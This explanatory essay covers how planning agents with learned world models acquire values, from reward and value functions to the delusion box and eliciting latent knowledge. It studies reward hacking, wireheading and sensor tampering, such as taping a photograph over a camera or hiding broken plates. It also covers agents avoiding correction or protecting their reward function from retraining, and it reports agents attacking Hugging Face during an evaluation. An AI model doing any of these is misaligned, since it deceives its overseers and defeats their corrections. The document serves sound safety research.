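# How agents that plan with learned world models acquire their values

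## What a planning agent needs besides predictions

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by first working out where each option would lead. Chess engines have done this for decades, using rules that programmers wrote. Some newer agents learn the rules from data, using a neural network called a world model that trains on video, game play or robot logs to predict what follows from an action. Some world models predict the next state of the environment, and some predict the next camera image. Many current ones predict a "latent" state, an internal numerical code that represents the image and takes much less computation.

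A world model takes a situation and an action and predicts the result. It does not rank the predictions, so the agent also needs a planner and an evaluator. The planner tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks one that the evaluator scores highly. The evaluator may be a formula that an engineer wrote, a network trained on human ratings, or an estimate that the agent has built up from past rewards. The agent's values are in the evaluator, because replacing it changes how the agent behaves even if the world model and planner stay the same.

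### Reward, return, value and utility

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward and moves to a new state $s'$, which depends only on $s$, $a$ and perhaps chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

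The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each step, saying how good that step is in itself, whatever it leads to later. The return is the sum of the rewards along a course of events, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps to a certain policy. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, write it $v^\pi(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

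$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v^\pi(s')\,\right],$$

which says that the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step ends. A close relative is the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) defines as the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

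Reward and value are easy to confuse. Picking up a dirty plate may earn no reward at all and still have a high value, because a clear table lies a few steps further on. Values follow from rewards, given a policy and the way the world works, and the Bellman equation cannot produce the rewards by itself. A reward of zero everywhere, paired with a value of zero everywhere, satisfies it perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues name this as a degenerate solution that an agent could slide into if it only made its model and its values agree with each other, and they keep the rewards observed in the real environment in the training for that reason. (They also count the reward function as part of the "model", as many papers do. Keeping the two apart makes it easier to see where the values come from.)

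Decision theory uses a broader notion, the utility function, which assigns a number to a whole outcome or history. The agent maximises the expected value of that number. A return is a utility calculated by adding up values for each step, but not every utility can be calculated this way. For example, a host may not mind a broken plate or a stained tablecloth alone, but may consider the evening ruined if both happen. Adding a fixed penalty for each mishap can't represent this preference unless the state records what has already gone wrong.

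### Clearing a table

Suppose a household robot must clear a table after dinner, and its world model correctly predicts the results of three plans. The designer sets the reward at +10 for a clear table, −1 for each minute and −30 if the plates are lost. Rewards are not discounted, and the table counts as clear even if plates break on the way.

| Plan | Time | Chance of losing the plates | Score | Score without the plate term |
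|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carry the plates singly | 3 min | 1% | 6.7 | 7 |
| B: carry them in a stack | 1 min | 20% | 3 | 9 |
| C: sweep them into the bin | ½ min | 100% | −20.5 | 9.5 |

Plan A scores 10 − 3 − 0.01 × 30 = 6.7, and the robot carries the plates one at a time. If the designer forgets the plate term, the ranking of the plans reverses and the robot throws the plates away, even though every prediction is still correct, including the prediction that the plates will end up in the bin.

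The agent uses the shortened formula as a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. The true reward is the full formula, which represents what the household wants. Reward hacking is scoring better on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward. The robot does this when it switches from plan A to plan C, gaining 2.5 points on the proxy and losing 27.2 on the true reward.

The penalty for breaking the plates does not have to be exactly right. If the penalty is $p$, carrying the plates singly scores $7 - 0.01p$, the stack scores $9 - 0.2p$, and the bin scores $9.5 - p$. The bin scores highest when $p$ is below 0.625, the stack from there up to about 10.5, and carrying singly above that. The robot would therefore still carry the plates singly if the designer set the penalty at 15 instead of 30, but at 10 it would choose the stack and break the plates one evening in five.

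So far the robot has simulated each plan to the end. Real planners often can't do this because it takes too much computation, but a value function lets them stop early. If plan A's breakage risk is spread evenly over its three minutes, then after one minute the robot has collected −1 for time and an expected −0.1 for breakage, a total of −1.1. The expected rewards still to come are +10 for the table, −2 for time and −0.2 for breakage, so the value at that point is 7.8. Adding the two totals gives 6.7, the same as the full simulation.

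Without the value function, a robot that looked only one minute ahead would score plan A at −1.1 and plan B, which is finished by then, at 3, so it would pick plan B. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), a paper on an agent that controls simulated robots, explains that a planner that adds up rewards over a limited horizon finds plans that are optimal only within that horizon. A learned value at the end of the horizon makes up for what the planner did not simulate.

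A value function always assumes a particular way of acting. The value of 7.8 assumes that the robot keeps carrying plates one at a time. If it were going to stack the rest, which would take two-thirds of a minute and carry a 20% risk, the value of the same moment would be only 10 − 0.67 − 6 ≈ 3.3.

### How a planner uses its evaluator

The table offers three plans, but a robot arm has endlessly many, since each action is a handful of continuous numbers. Planners for such problems sample. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses a common procedure, the cross-entropy method, to steer a real arm:

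1. Draw a batch of random action sequences from bell curves, one curve for each component of each action.
2. Run every sequence through the world model to get an imagined ending.
3. Have the evaluator score each ending.
4. Keep the best few sequences and move the bell curves, in mean and in spread, to fit them.
5. Repeat for several rounds and take the final mean as the plan.
6. Carry out the first action only, look at the world again, and start over.

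A planning agent may score many imagined futures to make one decision. The planner in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) draws 50 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, looking 5 to 25 steps ahead, for a total of 1,500 per decision. The method ranks sequences only by the evaluator's score, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) stresses, and that ranking determines which ones it keeps.

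Hansen and colleagues use a variant that takes a weighted average of the samples and draws some of them from a learned policy, so that the search does not start blind. Their score for a sequence of $H$ steps is the one-minute calculation from the table in general form,

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H),$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $R$ a learned reward model and $Q$ a learned action-value function.

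Even a planner that is a trained network depends on the evaluator in this way. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained one that improves a plan over a few rounds. It needs 9 imagined rollouts per decision, while the cross-entropy method in their comparison used 9,000. In each round, the planner receives the current plan, the evaluator's score for it, and how small changes to the plan would change that score. It gets all its information about the task from the evaluator's scores and these predicted changes.

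Board games call for a different kind of search, because the options at each turn are few and the consequences branch. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example, DeepMind's MuZero. MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures, adding one branch per simulation. Each simulation starts from the present position and moves down the tree. At each fork, it takes the action with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus, which is larger for actions the learned policy favours and shrinks the more often the action has been tried. When the simulation leaves the known tree, the world model computes one new state and the reward for reaching it, and the evaluator assigns a value to that state. MuZero then adds this value to the rewards collected along the path and includes the sum in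 the average at every fork it passed.

In the table-clearing case, suppose three earlier simulations had given "pick up one plate" an average of 5.0. A fourth collects −1.1 and stops at a state worth 7.8, for a total of 6.7, and the average rises to (3 × 5.0 + 6.7) / 4 ≈ 5.4. The search sends more of its later simulations down a branch when its average is higher. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, the agent chooses its real move, favouring the actions the search visited most.

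### Where current systems get their evaluators

MuZero got its rewards from the game, either +1 for a win and −1 for a loss or the Atari score, and a network learned from them to predict value. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) traces several approaches used in systems that work from camera images. PlaNet learned a reward model alongside its world model and searched with the cross-entropy method at every decision. Dreamer replaced that search with a policy and a value function trained on imagined experience. TD-MPC, the predecessor of the agent that Hansen and colleagues built, searches a short way ahead and uses a value estimate for what comes after.

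*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that acquires its values late in training. Its world model first trains on recorded Minecraft play without rewards. In a second phase, the researchers add a reward model, which learns from recordings labelled with rewards. These rewards are specific to Minecraft and come from the recordings' metadata, according to a revision of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that covers Dreamer 4. In the last phase, the policy practises inside the world model. The reward model scores each imagined step, and a value function estimates the rewards that would follow the imagined stretch. The discount factor is 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its size. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task of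 more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The finished policy acts without a search because all the evaluation happens in training.

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model in *V-JEPA 2*, uses no reward. It learned from about 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with no record of which task the arm was attempting or whether it succeeded. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the planner scores each plan by the distance between its predicted final latent state and the latent code of that picture. Planning in latent space takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning by generating video, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

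*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept this kind of evaluator and enlarged the world model, up to 8 billion parameters. Success on a real arm rose with model size. In tasks that involved moving an object, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, and smaller ones often dropped the object. Better predictions lead to better behaviour when the evaluator's score favours the right outcomes.

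How well a world model predicts does not determine whether distances in its latent space guide a planner correctly. Sommer and Schilling prove this for an exact world model, one whose predicted code for the next state always equals the code of the actual next state. If one goal lies at (1, 0) from the robot's present code and another at (0, 2), the first looks nearer. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold in both the encoder and the predictor keeps every prediction exact, but the distances become 10 and 2, so the second goal looks nearer. Prediction accuracy therefore gives no basis for choosing which of the two codes to plan with.

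How a planner scores its plans can greatly affect how often it succeeds. In a simulated world of two rooms joined by a doorway, a spot just behind the wall looks close but takes a long walk to reach. On the 100-step version of this task, with the world model LeWorldModel, Sommer and Schilling's cross-entropy planner succeeded 13.3% of the time when it scored plans by latent distance and 73.0% when it used a learned value function. The value function did not help with another world model, PLDM, where the planner succeeded 52.0% of the time with latent distance and 49.3% with the value function. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) kept LeWorldModel unchanged but measured distance along chains of neighbouring states from the training data instead of in a straight line. For the farthest goals, success rose from 27% to 95% in the two rooms and from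 81% to 100% with a two-jointed arm.

Agents built on language models do much the same in words. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a shared pattern in which the agent lists candidate actions, a world model describes what each would lead to, and a scoring rule picks one. The web agent WMA gets its scores from a value function. RAP runs a tree search with one language model as both world model and reasoner. Its rewards come from the probability the model assigns to an action, its confidence in the predicted state, and its rating of its own step. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), the same frozen language model proposes the actions and scores the predicted results.

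*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent does much worse with only good predictions or only a good evaluator than with both. Jev is a model that reads a list of options and returns a probability for each, without any reasoning text. The researchers tested it on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, using 134 games set in rooms absent from the game's training data. On its own, Jev solved 42. When told to put a clean butter knife in the drawer, for example, it took the dirty knife there without washing it. The researchers then ran every available command in a copy of the game and showed Jev the text the game would print next, and it solved 79. When they also listed the commands that would become possible afterwards, such as washing the knife once the robot stands at the sink, it solved 116, or 87%. Given all the same information,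 a crude evaluator that picked the option sharing the most words with the task solved 18.

That experiment tested only one model, Jev, and used a perfect copy of the game for lookahead. A learned simulator is less accurate. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used language models to predict the board in Diplomacy, a strategy game in which all players move at once. When the model was not given the other players' orders, it overestimated how well plans would work in the real game. Choosing a plan because the world model wrongly predicts a good result is called model exploitation, and it can happen even with a flawless evaluator.

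### Three routes to an evaluator

A value function trained on rewards, like the one in Dreamer 4, reflects whatever those rewards contained, so someone has to decide what to reward. The designer of the table-clearing robot could specify this directly by assigning −30 to "plates lost", providing a picture of the finished kitchen, or describing the chore in a sentence. This works to the extent that the designer thinks of everything that matters, but a penalty for lost plates is the kind of thing people leave out because it seems too obvious to mention.

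The designer could also train the evaluator on human judgements. People watch pairs of clips of the robot at work and say which they prefer, and a network learns to give the preferred clip the higher score. People don't have to assign a numerical value to a plate. They only have to dislike seeing the robot put one in the bin, but someone has to show them a clip where that happens.

The designer could also infer the value of the plates from behaviour, by watching the household clear its own table. Someone who carries the plates one at a time spends two extra minutes to cut the risk from 20% to 1%. If losing a minute counts as losing one point, and if the person knows the odds and acts on them, the plates must be worth more than 2 / 0.19 ≈ 10.5 points to them. The designer can't tell how much more from this observation, because someone who values the plates at 11 points would clear this table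 the same way as someone who values them at 300.

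## Preferences about observations and preferences about the world

The designer's formula gives the table-clearing robot +10 for a clear table, but the robot has no direct access to the table's state. It has camera images, perhaps a reward signal from some device, and its world model's estimate of what is in the room. The evaluator must take one of these as input, and the choice matters once the robot can interfere with its own instruments.

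Suppose the robot could tape a photograph of a clear table over its camera lens in a quarter of a minute. An accurate world model predicts that the dirty plates will stay where they are and that the camera will show a clear table. If the evaluator scores the predicted images, this plan gets 10 − 0.25 = 9.75 and beats carrying the plates one at a time, which gets 6.7. If the evaluator scores the predicted contents of the room, the plan gets −0.25. The predictions are the same in both cases, so a better world model would not fix an evaluator that scores images.

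### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. Each action consists of a move in the environment and a small program $d$ for the box. If the environment sends the observation $o^e$, the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. The idealised agents have unlimited computing power and differ in what gives them utility.

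The reinforcement-learning agent gets its utility from a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It does not have to be certain that the box exists. If $P$ is the probability that it does, and $\bar r$ is the average reward for working honestly, then using the box is worth at least $P$ per step and working is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore switches to the box by the time

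$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns 0.5 on average switches once it is two-thirds sure, and one that earns 0.9 on average switches once it is about 91% sure. Exploring the environment can raise $P$ as high as needed.

A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If faking those observations with the box takes two steps and actually reaching the goal takes five, the agent will use the box when faking has more than a 1/8 chance of working. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, programs the box to produce monotonous observations.

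Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constantly using the box. Its utility comes from ruling out possible explanations of its environment, and a signal it wrote itself rules out very few of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this preference as valuing what the agent learns rather than what the world does. Ring and Orseau recommend this agent for general intelligence, but it is not much use for a practical task such as clearing a table.

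The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward and can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau also considered what it would do if the environment could alter its code. In a simplified case, an agent whose reward is already fixed at the maximum does best by acting like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Faking the reward therefore does not make the agent harmless, because it still has a reason to stop anyone from changing its code.

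Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with arguments that fall short of full proofs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related proof, which assumes that some action rewires the reward so that every later reward is larger than any genuine one could be. An optimal reward maximiser then takes that action whatever it believes about the world. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, since the agent would have no reason to tamper if tampering gave less reward than honest work.

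Interfering with one's own reward signal is called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and neglected to eat. According to GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before the delusion box was proposed that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would take control of its reward channel.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. If a robot throws plates away because its reward formula has no term for them, the formula is still calculated as the designer wrote it, and adding the term solves the problem. Adding terms for other things the camera can see won't help if the robot wireheads by taping a photograph over the lens, because the measurement itself is then false.

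Limiting the total reward a signal can give does not reliably prevent wireheading either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested this in two tasks with a signal modelled on satiation, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The trained agents relieved their needs and ended their episodes without solving the task, although solving it was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked. With a modest penalty for the reset, agents solved the task again. Unlike Ring and Orseau's agents, which use the box because it is their best option, these agents learned a suboptimal policy.

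### Computing utility from the model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first finds the model that best explains its history $h$, meaning all its actions and observations so far:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $q$ is a candidate program for the environment, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that it would produce those observations in response to those actions. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The prior $\rho(q)$ is $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the prior.

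Calling the winning program $q_0$, the agent then computes utility from the model's internal states:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

Each $z$ is a possible history of those internal states. If the model gives a 90% probability that the table is clear, and a clear table is worth 10 and any other table 0, the utility is 9. The history must include the agent's own actions so that, after the robot tapes the photograph over its lens, the model can attribute the picture of a clear table to the photograph, and the probability that the real table is clear stays low.

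One of Hibbard's two worked examples has a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment draws a new value at random. The agent gets 1 point whenever its guess from the previous step matches the variable, and it can also overwrite what it observes. If it leaves its observations alone, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting them, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. If the designer had instead rewarded a match between the guess and the *observation*, the agent could have written its own guess into the observation and scored 1 every time.

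The case against self-deception rests on five premises:

1. The evaluator scores the model's estimate of the world, and the part that it scores does not include the readings of the agent's sensors.
2. The model correctly predicts what tampering does. The photograph changes the image and leaves the plates on the table.
3. The model takes the agent's own actions into account when it interprets what the agent sees.
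4. The agent needs fresh observations to act well.
5. The agent scores every plan with its present utility function, including plans to change that function.

With the first three in place, the robot gains nothing from the photograph. The fourth gives it a reason to keep the lens clear, since a robot that can't see will drop plates. Hibbard points out that this reason disappears once the agent has learned a fully predictable environment, because further observations add no information. The agent then has no motive to deceive itself, but its utility function places no extra value on seeing clearly.

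The fifth premise rules out the possibility that the agent rewrites its utility function to value photographs and then gains utility from them. Hibbard proves that the agent will not do this if its discount rate is constant, if the environment cannot read or alter its program, and if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. He gives no general proof that the agent will refuse to use the delusion box, only the two examples.

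### Where the premises can fail

A utility function over states of the world can still favour wireheading. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give the example of a function that returns whatever the agent's reward sensor will report in a given state. This is a utility function over states because the sensor is part of the world, but the agent maximises it by tampering with the sensor. They prove that the incentive to tamper disappears if the utility depends only on parts of the state other than the sensor.

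This affects robot systems such as V-JEPA 2-AC, whose evaluator compares latent codes of images. A good enough photograph of the finished kitchen, held in front of the camera, would produce nearly the same code as the kitchen itself, so such an evaluator is closer to scoring observations than the term "latent state" suggests.

The second premise requires an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model will get into simpler trouble first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But this reply doesn't cover an agent whose model is right about nearly everything and wrong about rare actions, such as covering the camera. That agent would do its chores competently until it found the mistake in its model.

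Small changes to an image can mislead a learned model about the present state. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) considers an attacker who knows the model's weights and can alter each observation slightly without touching the real environment. In a simulated arm task, the altered images move the model's encoding towards that of a different state, so the planner and the evaluator then work from the wrong state. The attacker is an outsider, but the result shows that an evaluator that reads the model's state still depends on the camera.

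Hibbard's method also needs a utility function before the agent has learned the model that the function refers to. He proposes that designers write a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to something in the model. If the description matches nothing, or several things, the agent either fails or keeps exploring. Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and that designers know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions, but finding what people value inside a learned model is itself a hard problem.

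### Reward as evidence

Reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid the need to write the utility function in advance. In Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning, the agent still receives a reward signal but treats it as evidence about an unknown true utility function $u^*$. This approach builds on Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal for agents that learn what to value.

In this model, a person looks at the state $s$ and gives an inner reward, $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ represents any change its sensors make to the signal. The agent assigns probability $B(r \mid s)$ to receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, taking any tampering into account. It also assigns probability $C(u)$ to $u$ being the true utility function, and $C(r \mid s)$ is the total probability of the functions that give $s$ the value $r$.

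Treating rewards as evidence does not prevent wireheading by itself. Everitt and Hutter show why with a chess example, and the same numbers work for the plates. Suppose the robot thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the household would hate to see the plates in the bin (−1) and a one-third chance that it would be glad to get rid of them (+1). Carrying the plates is worth 0 either way. The robot considers binning the plates and rigging its reward sensor to show +1. Only the second hypothesis gives +1 for binned plates, so the robot predicts that seeing this reward will make it certain the household wanted them gone. It therefore scores the plan at 1 and prefers it to carrying the plates.

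Everitt and Hutter prove that the utility the agent expects after updating on a reward always equals that reward, so the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

Their remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is allowed only if

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. With the rigged sensor, the robot is certain of receiving +1, while its beliefs about the household give +1 a probability of only one-third. The two numbers differ, so the robot may not take this action. It may still bin the plates with the sensor intact, but that scores ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, and it carries them instead. For allowed actions, the value reduces to

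$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

which no longer contains the observed reward. The agent can still learn from the rewards that it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge: deciding to look should not change your estimate of whether there is any, but seeing the milk should.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, some of which altered the reward signal. The ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state that showed the maximum reward. The restricted agent inferred $C$ from two states known to be untampered, and under most settings its allowed actions led only to untampered states.

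The method's main attraction is that the designer does not need to list the ways the agent could tamper, but it does require a set of candidate utility functions and a prior over them that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensors are intact. Everitt and Hutter left open how to find these for a realistic agent. They also assume that at least one action passes the test and that sensors fail only if the agent sabotages them. Their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

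### Judging the future by the present reward function

In most systems the reward function is a computer program, often one that people can update, so an agent might interfere with the program as well as with its input. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse both and call them reward function tampering and input tampering. In a real case in 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

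Everitt and colleagues' main remedy for tampering with the program is to make the agent judge future states by its current reward function. An ordinary agent at time $k$ maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function installed at the later time $t$. The redesigned agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, so replacing its reward function later with one that gives higher rewards does not increase the sum.

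The agent may still care what its later self will do. Suppose the robot's formula has no term for plates, and the household is about to add one. Under the present formula, binning the plates scores 2.5 points more than carrying them one at a time, so a robot that foresees the correction would give up as much as 2.5 points to avoid it. Another version of the design plans as if the present formula will govern all its later actions, so it expects no benefit from avoiding the correction.

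Everitt and colleagues compare agent designs in a grid world where the user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also step on tiles that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds.

| Design | Optimal behaviour | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Makes both objects pay, then collects both | None that prevent tampering |
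| Present reward function, later changes foreseen | Avoids the user and the tiles, gathers rocks | The reward function does not itself affect the world, gives no information about how the world will change, and scores only states |
| Present reward function, later changes ignored | Accepts the correction, gathers diamonds | The reward function does not itself affect the world, and scores only states |
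| Learning the intended reward directly | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds | The designer has correctly specified how the user's feedback relates to the intended reward |
| Using the reward function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the user's correction, gathers diamonds | The agent can learn how the user makes corrections and predict them for a course of events that did not happen |

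These assumptions can fail in practice. For example, if other people can read an agent's reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it to look cooperative. The last two designs let the agent prepare for corrections, but they leave an incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. They also say that the choice between foreseeing and ignoring changes to the reward function depends on whether protecting it from accidents matters more than letting the user correct it. For the robot with the missing plate term, letting the household correct it clearly matters more.

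*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent that judges plans by its present reward (or utility) function will not change that function, but notes that the agent may still alter the observations that go into it. In a second grid world, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. Following Hibbard, Everitt and colleagues propose that the reward function should take as input the agent's belief about the state, the same summary the agent uses to plan.

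This creates another problem when the model changes. Suppose the present model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old order will now reward the opposite outcome. The agent can again either foresee such changes, and perhaps protect its old model from retraining, or plan as if they won't happen.

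A reward based on beliefs also requires that the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done, and that the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which trains for care, has the same requirement. Its objective measures the actual state of the person being cared for, because reports about that state can be false. Applying this to a model that receives language or other raw input requires the model to first work out who needs what and how an action would affect them. Whether large models form such a description internally remains an open question.

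## Finding what is valued inside a learned model

Suppose the household notices the missing term and adds −30 for lost plates to the robot's formula. To apply this term, the evaluator has to determine whether the plates are lost in each future the planner simulates. A world model written by a programmer would contain a variable for each plate. A learned model has a latent state, which may consist of hundreds of unlabelled numbers, and the information about one plate may be spread across many of them.

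Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small network that takes the latent state and estimates one chosen quantity. The designer could show people 1,000 clips of the robot at work, ask them to mark whether the plates are intact, and train a probe to predict those marks from the latent states. The probe's output would then supply the new term in the formula.

The marks record what people concluded from the clips, which may differ from what happened to the plates. Suppose five clips contain a plate with a crack on its underside, and people mark it as intact. A probe that detects broken plates would fail to match five of the 1,000 marks, while a probe that predicts what a person would conclude would match them all, so training favours the second probe. If people make no mistakes, both probes fit the data equally well, and training on it favours neither.

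The difference affects which plan the planner chooses. One possible plan is to carry the plates in a stack and, if they break, spend a quarter of a minute pushing the pieces under the sofa. Its true score is 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 30.25 = 2.95. A probe that predicts people's conclusions registers no loss, so the plan scores 8.95 and beats carrying the plates one at a time. Scoring the model's state instead of the camera image was supposed to stop plans from gaining points by hiding damage, but an evaluator with the wrong probe still scores how things appear to people.

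### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A learned model predicts what the building's camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, a network learns to predict their judgements, and a search picks the actions that lead to the best-looking video. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

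The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can give reliable answers only for simple cases, so the reporter has to generalise from those to complicated ones.

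To see how this could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead record what is at each point in space. Two kinds of reporter would fit the training answers:

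- The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space, checks which of the human's locations that corresponds to, and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would always produce the direct translator, and tested each proposal by trying to describe a conceivable case in which it would fail.

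| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who planned the tampering labels the video | They know about tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a very careful observer, who still misses tricks that no human understands |
| AI assistants help people understand more | People can label harder cases correctly | Explaining everything the predictor has learned may cost far more than training it did |
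| People adopt whatever model predicts best | They then know as much as the predictor | The best model may have no variable for "diamond" |
| Training favours simpler reporters | A translator does not need to contain a whole model of a person | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complex than simulating a person |
| Training favours reporters that compute less | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | The training cases may be easy enough to make simulating a person cheaper |
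| Training favours reporters that use early steps of the predictor's computation | The theft comes before its effects on the video | Tampering may settle what people will believe before the theft takes place |

These counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often it would fail with real networks. Christiano and colleagues study the worst case because they worry that a method that works on today's systems could fail on more capable ones. They leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could make translation the less demanding option.

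They use the term "ontology identification" for one part of the problem, finding how a learned model's variables correspond to a person's. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model contains. They were unsure whether this part made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty. The rest includes handling predictors that do more than apply a fixed model, such as ones that learn while they run or pursue goals of their own.

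### When the agent replaces its model

A designer who attaches the right label may lose it when the agent learns a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function refers to states of its old model and may have no meaning in the new one. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by how the atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model without atoms, it can no longer calculate its utility.

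De Blanc's solution is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and apply the old utility function to the result. The translation $\phi$ may be uncertain, in which case it gives a probability for each old state. A second translation, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes from old states to new ones. He chooses the two so that each model can stand in for the other:

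$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x \quad\text{and}\quad \phi\,T_1^x\,\phi^{-1} \approx T_0^x.$$

Here $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$ in the old and new models. The first condition means that translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there and translating back should give about the same result as taking the action in the new model. The translated models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatches with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and has a computer search for the translations with the smallest total.

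De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, it can tell when it is at either end, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best translation his search found. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third cell of the old corridor.

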